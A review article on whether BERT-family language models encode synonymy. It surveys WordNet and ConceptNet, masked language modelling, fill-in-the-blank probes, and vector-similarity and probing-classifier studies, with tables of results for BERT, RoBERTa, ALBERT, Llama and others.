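# Do BERT-family language models know synonyms? Evidence from probes, benchmarks and training experiments

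## What synonymy is, and which models are compared

Researchers at Google released BERT, a neural network for analysing text, in 2018. They trained it on English books and Wikipedia, with no dictionary and no human labels, by hiding words and adjusting the network until it guessed them well. BERT and later models such as RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, DeBERTa and ModernBERT are usually called the BERT family. With further training, these models can answer questions about a passage, sort texts into categories or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

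All of those tasks seem to require knowing that different words can mean the same thing. Lin, Miao and colleagues (2020), in *Commonsense knowledge adversarial dataset that challenges ELECTRA*, give the example "Which direction did Romans use to drift through the Rhine?" and the same question with "way" in place of "direction". A person reads both as the same question. Researchers have tested in several ways whether BERT-family models also treat such pairs as the same, and whether they could have learned to do so from raw text.

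### Synonyms and near-synonyms

The strictest definition of synonymy, usually credited to Leibniz, makes two expressions synonymous if swapping one for the other never changes whether a sentence is true. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, point out that hardly any pairs of words meet this definition. They use a weaker one, in which two words are synonyms in a given context if swapping them there doesn't change whether the sentence is true. For example, "plank" can replace "board" in a sentence about carpentry, but not in one about a company's directors. They also prefer to treat synonymy as one end of a scale of similarity rather than a yes-or-no matter.

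Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, gives a definition of synonymy that a computer can apply. A word is a pair of a form and a sense, and two words are synonymous if they share at least one sense. "Board" is therefore a synonym of both "plank" and "committee", although those two are not synonyms of each other. Because two words need to share only one sense, a list of synonyms without their senses is a poor guide to which word can replace which.

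A word's synonyms depend on which sense is meant. HyperDic, an online dictionary whose definitions match WordNet's, lists twelve noun senses and two verb senses for "house". It gives the synonyms "family", "household", "home" and "menage" for a group of people living together, "firm" for a company, and "theater" for a playhouse. It gives no synonyms for the legislative chamber or the dwelling, though it lists broader terms for the dwelling, such as "home" and "abode".

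Lin and colleagues use a question about the parliament of the Australian state of Victoria, "What is the term of office for each house member?" Readers of the passage know which house is meant. "Household" is a synonym of "house" in other contexts but makes no sense here. "Chamber" would fit, but HyperDic doesn't list it. Lexicographers also disagree on how many senses "house" has. A University of Colorado inventory, *house-n; 13 Senses*, lists thirteen for the noun alone.

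Even within one sense, two words are rarely fully interchangeable. Edmonds and Hirst (2002) argue in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* that absolute synonyms, which could replace each other anywhere with no change of meaning or effect, hardly exist outside dialect pairs and technical terms ("groundhog" and "woodchuck" come close). Most of the synonyms in a thesaurus are near-synonyms. Lies, fibs and untruths are all false, but a lie is deliberate, a fib is deliberate and trivial, and someone may tell an untruth out of ignorance. "Skinny" and "slim" can describe the same figure but express different attitudes towards it. Other differences have little to do with meaning. People speak of a "daunting task" but not a "daunting job", and they say that cattle "die" in a drought, not that they "pass away".

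All of this also applies to tests that swap words to examine a language model. English allows "Nadia gave the museum the Van Gogh" but not "Nadia donated the museum the Van Gogh", so a model that handles the two sentences differently is responding to a real grammatical difference between the verbs.

### WordNet and ConceptNet

Much of the research on synonyms takes its word pairs from WordNet, a dictionary database that a team at Princeton University began in 1985. Its entries are synsets, or groups of words that share one sense, so {board, plank} and {board, committee} are separate entries. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues assumed that readers already know the concepts, so a synset only has to identify the right one, not explain it. Pointers connect synsets by relations such as "kind of" (a maple is a kind of tree) and "part of" (a brim is part of a hat).

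Antonymy, the relation between opposites, holds between particular words rather than between concepts. "Rise" and "fall" are antonyms, and so are "ascend" and "descend", but most people hesitate to call "rise" and "descend" antonyms. WordNet's coverage of synonyms is also limited. In 1995, Miller reported that it contained more than 118,000 word forms and estimated that about 40% of its words had a synonym, so most had none that could be substituted.

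ConceptNet is broader and looser than WordNet. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes it as a graph of triples such as (dog, HasA, tail), each with a start term, a relation and an end term. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, which collected basic everyday facts from volunteers, and it now also includes WordNet and the user-written dictionary Wiktionary, which supplies 18.1 million of its roughly 21 million links. Synonym and Antonym are two of its 36 core relations, alongside UsedFor, CapableOf and Causes. Unlike WordNet, it mostly does not divide words by sense. All the meanings of "lead" share one node, so a Synonym link from that node may not show whether it applies to the metal or the verb.

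Researchers disagree over what kind of knowledge synonymy is, partly because ConceptNet mixes different kinds of relations. Lin and colleagues class synonyms as commonsense knowledge because people apply them constantly and without noticing when they read. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) treats synonymy as lexical knowledge, one of the relations that structure a language's vocabulary.

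The second label seems better. Someone can know all about the habits of groundhogs without having heard the word "woodchuck", or know that the two words name the same animal without knowing that it burrows. A model could likewise fail on synonyms and still capture fairly well what nets are for. Evidence about synonyms and evidence about everyday inference are relevant to each other, but neither can replace the other.

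### Learning meaning from context

The usual explanation of how a network could learn synonyms from text alone is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris gave the example of "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which he was willing to call synonyms because, in a large enough collection of text, they occur in almost the same contexts. *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) separates two claims that Harris ran together, that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts and that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. A model that learns from text needs the second claim, but antonyms are a counterexample to it, since they occur in similar contexts and have opposite meanings.

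"Hot" and "cold" can both describe water, with the same words around them, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) points out that methods that compare contexts therefore tend to return both the synonym "conventional" and the antonym "informal" as relatives of "formal". This overlap is expected because antonyms are similar in meaning; hot and cold, for example, are both temperatures. ConceptNet's definition of Antonym, which *Topological properties and organizing principles of semantic networks* (2023) reproduces, includes the remark that people only count two concepts as antonyms if they are already quite similar.

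Mohammad and colleagues measured this in *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) by scoring how similar the contexts of the two words were in pairs of opposites, pairs of synonyms and random pairs. On average, opposites had slightly more similar contexts (0.064) than synonyms (0.056), and random pairs had the least similar (0.036). The differences were statistically significant. But scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.071 for opposites and 0.057 for synonyms, so a single pair's score is almost no help in telling whether the words are opposites or synonyms.

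Text does contain other clues. In the same study, opposites appeared within a few words of each other much more often than synonyms did, and English has constructions that bring them together, such as "either X or Y" and "from X to Y". Mohammad and colleagues also cite a 1989 experiment in which Charles and Miller removed an adjective from a sentence and asked people for the missing word. Most people did not confuse it with its opposite. A full sentence can therefore help tell a word from its opposite when counts of neighbouring words cannot. This is encouraging for BERT, which is trained on much the same task. But according to the review of earlier work in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), antonyms still lie too close to synonyms in the vectors that transformers produce.

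### How an encoder works

BERT and its relatives are transformer encoders. An encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one, called its static vector. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in BERT's base size. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens on both sides, giving some more weight than others. The top layer produces a contextual vector for each token. The word "house" has the same static vector in every sentence, but its contextual vector in a sentence about Cape Cod differs from the one in a sentence about the Victorian parliament. An encoder can therefore, at least in principle, distinguish between a word's senses.

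The training signal comes from masked language modelling. Devlin and colleagues, who introduced the method in *BERT* (2018), hid some of the tokens at random, 15% of them, and trained the network to predict each hidden token from the words on both sides. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, write out the calculation. If h is the contextual vector at the hidden position and e(w) the static vector of a word w, the network gives w the probability

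p(w | context) = exp(e(w) · h) / Σ exp(e(v) · h)

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. The penalty for that position is −log p of the word that actually stood there.

This formula gives no credit for synonyms. If the original word was "sofa" and the network put nearly all its probability on "couch", the penalty is the same as if it had put it on "giraffe". Over millions of sentences, though, the total penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often each word occurs in such a place. Words that fit the same blanks therefore come to receive high probability together, and since the probability depends on e(w) · h, training also tends to pull their static vectors towards each other. This applies to synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch", but also to antonyms such as "hot" and "cold", which both fit any sentence that leaves the temperature open. The distributional hypothesis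 is thus more or less built into the objective, including its difficulty in separating antonyms from synonyms.

This kind of pretraining produces a general-purpose network. To adapt it to a particular task, researchers add an output layer, usually just one, and continue training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. For SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the added layer marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights of the whole network, not only those of the new layer. So when a fine-tuned model mishandles a synonym, the cause may be the labelled examples rather than what the network learned from raw text.

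### The models

The table sets out the six models that matter most here. M stands for million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| Model | Year | Size | Training text | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 110M (base), 340M (large) | 3.3 billion words: BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia | Masked language modelling, plus judging whether one passage follows another |
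| RoBERTa | 2019 | 125M (base), 355M (large) | About 160 GB, some ten times BERT's: books, Wikipedia, news, web pages | Masked language modelling |
| ALBERT | 2019 | 12M (base) to 235M (xxlarge) | Mainly BERT's corpus | Masked language modelling, plus judging the order of two passages |
| ELECTRA | 2020 | 14M (small), 110M (base), 335M (large) | BERT's corpus; 33 billion tokens for the large model | Replaced token detection: spotting words that a small second network has put in |
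| DeBERTaV3 | 2021 | 184M (base), 435M (large) | About 160 GB | Replaced token detection |
| ModernBERT | 2024 | 149M (base), 395M (large) | 2 trillion tokens of web text, code and scientific writing | Masked language modelling |

Few pairs of models in this table differ in only one respect. RoBERTa was trained on far more text than BERT, so a gap between them on a synonym test could come from the data or from the changes to the training procedure. The same problem applies to comparing ELECTRA-large with BERT-large. The base versions are much more closely matched, because Clark and colleagues gave them the same number of parameters, the same corpus and the same amount of computation. ELECTRA-base scored 85.1 on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, and BERT-base scored 82.2. ALBERT's small parameter counts are a little misleading, because it reuses one set of weights in every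 layer but still has to run all the layers. Lin and colleagues incorrectly list ELECTRA-small at 110 million parameters, while Clark and colleagues, who built it, give 14 million.

In 2026, people use these encoders to process text in bulk with little compute, and use much larger causal language models, such as Llama, for conversation. Causal models predict each next word from the preceding words only. Encoders turn documents and queries into vectors for search engines, re-rank search results, filter and label texts, and pick out names. Synonyms matter in all these tasks, most clearly in search, where the searcher and the document's author may have chosen different words.

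### What "encoding synonymy" can mean

Researchers who write that a model encodes synonymy, or knows synonyms, have had at least three different abilities in mind.

Cao and colleagues test whether a model can supply a synonym. They give the model a noun followed by "is also known as" and a blank, then check whether its top-ranked words for the blank include a synonym from WordNet. The method needs no further training and is close to a masked language model's pretraining task. It doesn't suit ELECTRA, because ELECTRA's developers discard the small word-predicting network after pretraining and keep one that only classifies each word as original or replaced.

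A model's vectors may also encode synonymy, whether or not the model can produce the word. The simplest check is to measure whether the vectors of synonyms lie closer together than those of other word pairs. A more sensitive check is a probing classifier, a small second model that receives the vectors of two words and learns to predict whether a given relation holds between them. Cao and colleagues are wary of these classifiers because their parameters are also trained. A good score may show that the vectors already contained the information, or that the classifier learned the relation during its own training.

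Another ability is keeping the right answer when a word in a task item is replaced by a synonym, such as "direction" by "way". Lin and colleagues built the dataset QADS, a reworded version of SQuAD questions, to test this. Of the three abilities, this is the one users would notice, but it is also the easiest to misread. A model that ignores the replaced word can keep its answer without knowing the synonym, and a model that knows the synonym can lose its answer if the replacement fits the wrong sense of the original word.

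## Asking models to supply a synonym

To test whether a model can supply a synonym, researchers use fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "a couch is also known as a ___". BERT-family models find synonyms on these tests, but much less often than people do, and they often rank an opposite above a synonym.

### How the test works

Researchers start with word pairs whose relation is already known, usually from WordNet or ConceptNet, and write a template for that relation, such as "X and Y are the same". They replace X with one word of a pair and Y with a blank. As in pretraining, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. The score depends on how high the expected word ranks by probability.

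Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "children and ___ are opposite". The right answer is "adults", but "kids" also goes naturally with "children", so a model that had only learned which words belong together could produce either. To answer reliably, the model must also use the word "opposite" when it ranks the candidates. Similarly, to answer a synonym prompt, the model has to connect the two words and respond to the relation named in the prompt.

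Because the method involves no further training, a good score must come from what the model learned in pretraining. A bad score is harder to interpret because, as Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) point out in *oLMpics*, a model may have the relevant knowledge and still fail when the template is unlike its training text.

### Synonyms and antonyms from ConceptNet

Kwon and colleagues turned ConceptNet triples for 37 relations into prompts. The Synonym relation had about 28,000 triples and used the template "X and Y are same", while Antonym had about 3,900 and used "X and Y are opposite". They measured hits at K, the share of ConceptNet's answers that appear among the model's K most probable words.

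BERT-base ranked 16% of the listed synonyms first, 33% in the top ten and 53% in the top hundred. For BERT-large, the figures were 13%, 35% and 56%. Both models did better on synonyms than on the average relation, where BERT-base ranked 18% of the answers in the top ten and BERT-large 19%. A random ranking of BERT's roughly 30,000 vocabulary entries would put only about 0.3% of the answers in the top hundred, so BERT has clearly learned something about which words are related.

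A model can achieve a high hit rate without knowing the relation, though. On the MadeOf relation, BERT-base had more than half of the answers in its top ten, largely because it predicted "wood", "metal" and "glass" for almost everything. It even ranked "wood" first as the material of butter. Stock answers like these don't work for synonyms, but a model might still return a closely related word regardless of which relation the prompt specifies.

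To check whether BERT could tell synonyms from antonyms, Kwon and colleagues put the same word into both the synonym template ("are same") and the antonym template ("are opposite"). BERT-base gave the same top answer to both in 61% of cases, and BERT-large in 58%. They also scored the answers to each prompt against the list for the other relation. With the synonym prompt, BERT-large's top ten answers included 40% of the listed antonyms and 35% of the listed synonyms. The two percentages come from different lists of words, so the five-point gap means little. But if BERT-large could tell the relations apart, the share of antonyms should have been close to zero.

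Three years later, the same group extended the experiment to RoBERTa, ALBERT and the GPT models in *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2022). They also chose their prompts more carefully. They wrote four Synonym templates, generated grammatical variants of each, and for every triple kept the sentence to which GPT-1 assigned the highest probability per word. They compared results for synonyms and antonyms only on words for which ConceptNet lists both. The table shows their results for some of the encoders, in per cent.

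| Model | Listed synonyms ranked first | Listed synonyms in top ten | Listed antonyms in top ten, on synonym prompts | Same first word for both relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.6 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 45.2 |
| BERT-large | 8.5 | 27.7 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, version 2 | 9.1 | 27.5 | 33.3 | 52.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 4.1 | 15.8 | 12.2 | 21.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 17.5 | 37.8 | 30.9 | 19.3 |

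RoBERTa-large found the most synonyms and was the least likely to give the same first word for synonym and antonym prompts. Its top ten answers to synonym prompts still contained about as many antonyms as BERT's, so the wording of the prompt mainly affected which word came first. RoBERTa-base found fewer synonyms than BERT-base, although it was trained on about ten times as much text. GPT-3, though much larger at 175 billion parameters, still gave the same first word for both kinds of prompt 47% of the time.

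Some of this overlap may be harmless, because a model that repeats the word it was given will produce the same answer to both prompts without confusing synonyms with antonyms. Repetition cannot explain the antonyms in the third column.

### People and models on the same prompts

A score of 35% is hard to judge without knowing how people would do, since they might also miss the particular word that ConceptNet lists. Cao and colleagues therefore gave people and models the same prompts. Their synonym test has 211 nouns and seven templates, including "is also called", "is similar to", "is indistinguishable from" and "the word X means nearly the same as the word Y". Some templates need "a" or "an" before the blank, which would reveal whether the answer starts with a vowel sound. For these, they ran each model with both articles and combined the results, weighted by how common each article is in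 American English.

The accepted answers are the noun's WordNet synonyms in any of its senses, an average of three per noun. This is a lenient way to handle ambiguity. For "ending", both "termination" and "conclusion" count, though they belong to different senses. Cao and colleagues removed any word that was related to the noun in two ways, for instance as a synonym in one sense and a narrower term in another.

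The researchers recruited 48 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing service. Four people saw each prompt, and each typed up to five nouns. The researchers pooled the answers and ranked them by frequency, so the human scores describe small groups rather than individuals, which probably raises the scores a little. The models were BERT and RoBERTa in their base and large sizes, and Llama-3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

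Let L(w, p) be the ranked list of answers for noun w in prompt p, and Y(w) the set of accepted synonyms. Square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. Two of the measures are then

soundness = average of [the first word of L(w, p) is in Y(w)]

completeness = average of (number of words from Y(w) among the first k in L(w, p)) / (number of words in Y(w))

where k is the number of accepted synonyms, or the length of the list if that is shorter. Both averages run over the prompts for each noun and then over the nouns. Soundness rewards a correct first answer, and completeness rewards finding all the synonyms.

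Synonymy also works in both directions. If "reply" is a synonym of "answer", then "answer" is a synonym of "reply". For a pair of synonyms w and v,

symmetry = average of [v is in the top five of L(w, p)] × [w is in the top five of L(v, p)]

so a model gets credit only if each word leads to the other.

The last measure, distinguishability, concerns confusion between relations. Besides synonymy and antonymy, the study covers broader terms, narrower terms, parts and wholes. Let δ(r, s) be the average position, on a scale from 0 (top) to 1 (bottom), of words in relation s when the prompt asks for relation r. Then

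D(r, s) = max(δ(r, s) − δ(r, r), 0)

If synonyms average 0.1 and antonyms average 0.5 on synonym prompts, the score for that pair of relations is 0.4. Six relations give 30 ordered pairs. To combine the 30 scores into one number, Cao and colleagues counted the pairs that score above a threshold and averaged that count over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

People had a symmetry score of 0.65 for synonyms, well above Llama-70B (0.34), BERT-large (0.28), RoBERTa-large (0.27) and Llama-8B (0.21). The two large encoders scored higher than Llama-8B by a statistically significant margin, although Llama-8B has more than twenty times as many parameters. On distinguishability, people scored 21.3 out of 30, and the models ranged from 7.5 for BERT-base to 12.3 for Llama-70B.

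Averaging the count over all thresholds is mathematically the same as adding up the 30 values of D, so 12.3 is not the number of pairs that Llama-70B can tell apart. Dividing by 30 gives an average D of about 0.71 for people, 0.41 for Llama-70B and 0.25 for BERT-base. The models separated the relations to some extent, but the relations overlapped much more in their rankings than in people's.

Many of the models' answers were not related to the noun in any of the six ways. BERT-large did best on this measure, but 22% of its answer lists contained no related word, compared with 4% of the human lists.

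### How much depends on the template

These scores are averages over all seven templates, including ones that work poorly for a particular model. Cao and colleagues also report each model's result on its best template, and those results are considerably different.

| Model | First word is a synonym | First word is an antonym, on antonym prompts | Symmetry for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
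| BERT-large | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Llama-8B | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Llama-70B | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

With its best template, Llama-70B has a symmetry of 0.66, about the same as the human average. Its rate of correct first answers, 0.65, also falls within the human range of 0.54 to 0.75 on the five relations other than antonymy. Picking the best template after seeing the results inflates the models' scores, and the human figures are averages over all templates. Even so, much of the gap between people and Llama-70B seems to come from the wording of the templates. Llama did best with templates that explicitly call X and Y words, such as "the word X has a similar meaning as the word Y".

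Even with its best template, RoBERTa-large ranked a synonym first only 27% of the time, and BERT-base only 6%. Both gave a correct antonym more than half the time when the prompt asked for one, so they can handle the format but are specifically bad at producing synonyms.

Larger models did better on synonyms than smaller ones from the same family. Over all seven templates, the larger size raised soundness by 0.05 in BERT, 0.10 in RoBERTa and 0.11 in Llama. Cao and colleagues conclude that size does not reliably help, which is fair across all six relations, since Llama's average gain in soundness was only 0.01 to 0.02. That average is well below Llama's gain on synonyms, partly because the larger Llama did worse on antonyms.

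### Why opposites come up so often

With one of the seven templates, people given "an answer is similar to a ___" most often wrote "response", "reply" and "solution", all of which are accepted synonyms. BERT-base ranked "question" first, followed by "answer" and "statement". BERT-large, both sizes of RoBERTa and Llama-8B also ranked "question" first, and Llama-70B ranked it third.

The wording of the prompt partly explains the antonyms. Questions and answers are similar in some respects, and hardly anyone would write that an answer is similar to a reply. But the pattern also appears with many other prompts. Cao and colleagues found that, whichever relation they prompted for, BERT and RoBERTa were worse at excluding antonyms from their answers than any other kind of word, which they call an antonymy bias. Llama showed this bias only mildly, and mainly on synonym prompts.

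They suggest this is because opposites often appear together in phrases such as "day or night", while synonyms do not, which fits the word counts of Mohammad and colleagues. A writer who has just used "couch" has little reason to add "sofa" in the same sentence. Masked language modelling trains a model to predict a word from its neighbours, so the model gets much more training in predicting "answer" from "question" than from "reply".

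Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but Kwon and colleagues provide some support for it. They counted how often the two words of each ConceptNet triple occur together in BERT's pretraining text. BERT-large was more likely to have the answer in its top hundred if the pair had occurred together often. For pairs with the same joint count, it did worse if the prompt word was very common. Both patterns are what one would expect if the model's success depends on the conditional probability

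P(answer | prompt word) ≈ (times both words occur together) / (times the prompt word occurs)

The analysis is correlational and pools all relations, but it helps explain another result from Cao and colleagues. They found almost no link between a model's scores and how common the individual words are, with median correlations below 0.30 for every model. The scores seem to depend on how often the two words occur together, which can't be determined from the frequency of either word alone.

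Fine-tuning BERT on correct answers helped less than one might expect. Kwon and colleagues trained it on a third of their ConceptNet triples, used another third for validation and tested it on the rest, rotating the three parts. Averaged over relations, the share of correct answers that BERT-base ranked first rose from about 8% to 30%. On synonym prompts, it ranked a listed antonym first about 3% of the time, down from 9%.

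On antonym prompts, however, the opposite error became more common, with listed synonyms in first place about 15% of the time, up from 7%. BERT-base also gave the same first word for both relations more often, in roughly 76% of cases, up from 45%. BERT-large changed in the same directions, but less sharply. Fine-tuning made the models much better at finding words that ConceptNet lists, but it did not make their answers depend more on which relation the prompt named.

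### Choosing between "not" and "really"

A model might recognise a synonym that it would never produce. Talmor and colleagues designed a task in which the sentence already contains both words of the pair. In "It was ___ hot, it was really cold", the blank should be "not", because "hot" and "cold" are opposites. With synonyms such as "fast" and "rapid", it should be "really". The score depends only on whether the model assigns a higher probability to "not" or "really", so guessing gives 50%.

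The researchers took the word pairs from ConceptNet and WordNet, keeping those that are frequent in Google's corpus of books. Half of the 500 test sentences contain synonyms and half antonyms. Two of the researchers assessed human accuracy at 90%. The researchers tested each model before and after training its word-predicting layer on up to 4,000 examples, leaving the encoder unchanged. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

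| Model | No training | Best result after training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 52 | 81 |
| BERT-large | 51 | 82 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 57 | 81 |
| RoBERTa-base | 57 | 87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75 | 91 |
| Static vectors only | 47 | 80 |

Whole-word masking is a variant of BERT's pretraining that hides all the pieces of a word together. The last row is a control in which a similar prediction layer receives older, static GloVe vectors instead of an encoder's output.

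Without training, only RoBERTa-large was clearly better than chance. After training, all the models scored well, but BERT's 81% or 82% could come almost entirely from the 4,000 examples, since the control, which used static vectors, reached 80%. In a further control, Talmor and colleagues removed everything from the sentence except the two adjectives and the blank. Averaged over the course of training, the BERT models' scores fell by only 6 to 9 points, while RoBERTa-large's fell by 21, so RoBERTa-large was evidently using the rest of the sentence.

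In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 29 models on the task without training them for it. RoBERTa-large again came first, with 74%. The largest T5, a 2.8-billion-parameter model that generates text in response to its input, scored 68%. Versions 1 and 2 of the largest ALBERT scored 66% and 65%, while the smaller ALBERT models mostly stayed near 50%. BART scored only 54%, although it has more parameters than RoBERTa-large and the same training data. Neither model size nor the amount of training text explains the ranking, and Lialin and colleagues suspect that small differences in masking or optimisation matter more.

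BERT's score near 50% is weak evidence that it doesn't know synonyms, because the task also requires understanding "not", which BERT is known to handle badly. On a small set of sentences such as "A robin is not a ___", Lialin and colleagues found that BERT-base and BERT-large always gave the false completion, here "bird", a higher probability than the true one. A model with this weakness would fail the task even if it knew every synonym in WordNet. RoBERTa-large's success is more informative, since it had to recognize how the adjectives were related and have some grasp of negation.

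### What fill-in-the-blank tests leave out

Scores on these tests depend on wording. BERT-base ranked 16% of the listed synonyms first in Kwon and colleagues' earlier study and 10% in their later one, which used different templates and a different selection of words. In the later study, across all relations, BERT-base had 18% of the answers in its top ten with the sentence the researchers chose for each triple, compared with an average of 14% over all the candidate sentences.

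Larger differences in wording can change which model scores higher. Lialin and colleagues rephrased the "not" or "really" task for GPT-2 as a question about whether one sentence was a synonym of the other. The smallest GPT-2 improved from 53% to 60%, and the largest dropped from 61% to 48%. On a different test, in which the model completes short everyday stories, adding a full stop after the blank raised BERT's accuracy from 3% to 53%. A low score with a single template is therefore very weak evidence about what a model knows, and a ranking of models based on one template is not much more reliable. Using seven templates, as Cao and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

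The tests also cover only part of the vocabulary. A standard blank holds one token, so the answer must be a single-token word. Kwon and colleagues dropped all other answers, and Cao and colleagues used only nouns that are single tokens in BERT, RoBERTa and Llama, so "eye-doctor" could not be an answer in either study. The remaining words are mostly common, and the results may not carry over to technical terms, rare words or phrases, for which a search engine or a reader might need synonyms most.

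Most of these prompts also present the word without a real context. In the related task of lexical substitution, a model has to suggest a replacement for a word in a given sentence, such as "board" in "The board rejected the merger". This is closer to how people use synonyms, but it is difficult for a masked language model. Hiding the word removes the meaning the model should preserve, so "The soup was too ___" can end in "hot", "cold" or "salty". If the word stays visible, the model is likely to predict it again. A good method has to combine fit with the sentence and similarity to the original word, so its results depend partly on how it weighs the two.

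Even adding a sentence to clarify a word's sense does not necessarily help. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Hanna and Mareček asked BERT for the category of a noun. When they put an example sentence before the prompt to show which sense they meant, accuracy fell by about 0.05.

None of these studies tested ELECTRA. Its main network estimates how likely each word in a text is to be a replacement, but does not predict words itself. Researchers can insert candidate words one at a time and compare these estimates, as some have done on commonsense tests, but the network does not directly produce a ranked vocabulary. ELECTRA's small generator can fill blanks, but testing it would not show what the main network has learned. Fill-in-the-blank results for BERT and RoBERTa therefore do not show whether ELECTRA's trouble with reworded questions comes from a lack of synonym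 knowledge.

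## Whether synonyms can be found in the models' word vectors

Every model in the BERT family, including ELECTRA, represents words as vectors, so researchers can look for synonymy in those vectors without having the model produce a word. Distances between vectors are an unreliable guide to synonymy, mostly because a contextual vector also contains so much information about the surrounding sentence. Probing classifiers can detect synonymy fairly well in the vectors of a large model that has processed both words together, but they detect little when the two words come from separate sentences.

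### How close synonyms lie

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. If a model encodes synonymy in the simplest way, "coach" should have a higher cosine with "bus" than with "bicycle".

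In *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, Garcia (2021) tested this with short sentences in English, Galician, Portuguese and Spanish. The dataset is built around homonyms, words such as "coach" that have unrelated meanings. For the vehicle sense, one sentence is "We're going to the airport by coach", and two others replace "coach" with the synonym "bus" and the non-synonym "bicycle". Two more sentences use "coach" and "bus" in other settings. A second group of five covers the sports sense, with "trainer" as the synonym and "president" as the non-synonym.

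Each test item has three words in their sentences, two that share a sense (a and b) and an outlier (c). The model passes if cos(a, b) is higher than both cos(a, c) and cos(b, c), so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Garcia made four tests from the same material by choosing different words and sentences. The table gives the share of English items each model passed. BERT's vectors are sums over its top four layers. fastText is a static method that builds a word's vector from pieces of its spelling.

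| Test | Example | Items | BERT-base | BERT-large | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in two senses | coach (bus), coach (bus), coach (trainer) | 52 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Synonyms and a synonym of the other sense | coach (bus), bus, trainer | 58 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Synonyms and the same word in its other sense | coach (bus), bus, coach (trainer) | 91 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Synonyms and a different word in a shared sentence | coach, bus, bicycle | 68 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

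BERT is very good at telling the senses of one word apart. fastText gives "coach" the same vector in every sentence, so it can't tell the word's senses apart and fails nearly every item in the third test. But in the last test, where the outlier appears in the same sentence as at least one of the synonyms, BERT-base does worse than fastText and not much better than guessing.

In one item, the vector for "match" in "He was watching a football match" should be closer to the vector for "game", in a sentence about two halves of 45 minutes, than to the vector for "stadium" in "He was watching a football stadium". Garcia traced the three vectors through BERT-base's layers and found that "match" did not end up near "game", because the vectors contained too much information from the surrounding words.

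The English result rests on only 68 items, all drawn from 14 homonyms. BERT-base passed 30 of them and fastText 39, while BERT-large matched fastText. But BERT-base also scored lower than fastText in the other languages, Galician (0.42 against 0.53), Portuguese (0.37 against 0.63) and Spanish (0.44 against 0.81). A larger Portuguese BERT scored 0.46, still well below fastText.

If the sentence dominates the vector, replacing "direction" with "way" in the question about the Romans and the Rhine will hardly change it. But replacing "direction" with "boat" might hardly change it either, so a stable answer would be little evidence that the model knows "direction" and "way" are synonyms.

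### Which layers and how many sentences

Garcia's main results use the top of the network, where vectors contain the most context. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, examined how much such choices matter. They made one fixed vector per word by averaging BERT-base's contextual vectors for it over up to 100 sentences. They then compared the cosines for 1,888 English word pairs with people's ratings of how similar the words are, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the pairs exactly as people do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

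| Layer | Input | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The correlation barely changes over the first four layers, drops to its lowest at layer 9 and recovers only slightly by the top layer. BERT's upper layers therefore obscure word-level similarity. The first layer is only marginally better than the input vectors, which contain no context.

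Averaging several lower layers worked better than any single layer, but in English the gain was tiny, with a best score of 0.518. BERT-large reached 0.531. Averaging a word's vectors over ten sentences worked better than giving BERT the word on its own, and using 100 sentences added almost nothing. Leaving out the vectors of the special markers that BERT places at the start and end of its input also helped.

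With the best of these settings, BERT's vectors matched people's ratings better than fastText's did in English, Finnish and Chinese. The comparison isn't strict, because the models learned from different text. But it does mean that BERT holds at least as much word-level information as a good static model, though the information is hard to extract. Choosing lower layers doesn't fully solve the problem that Garcia found. When Garcia ran the tests layer by layer, the contextual models still mostly scored below fastText on the hardest one.

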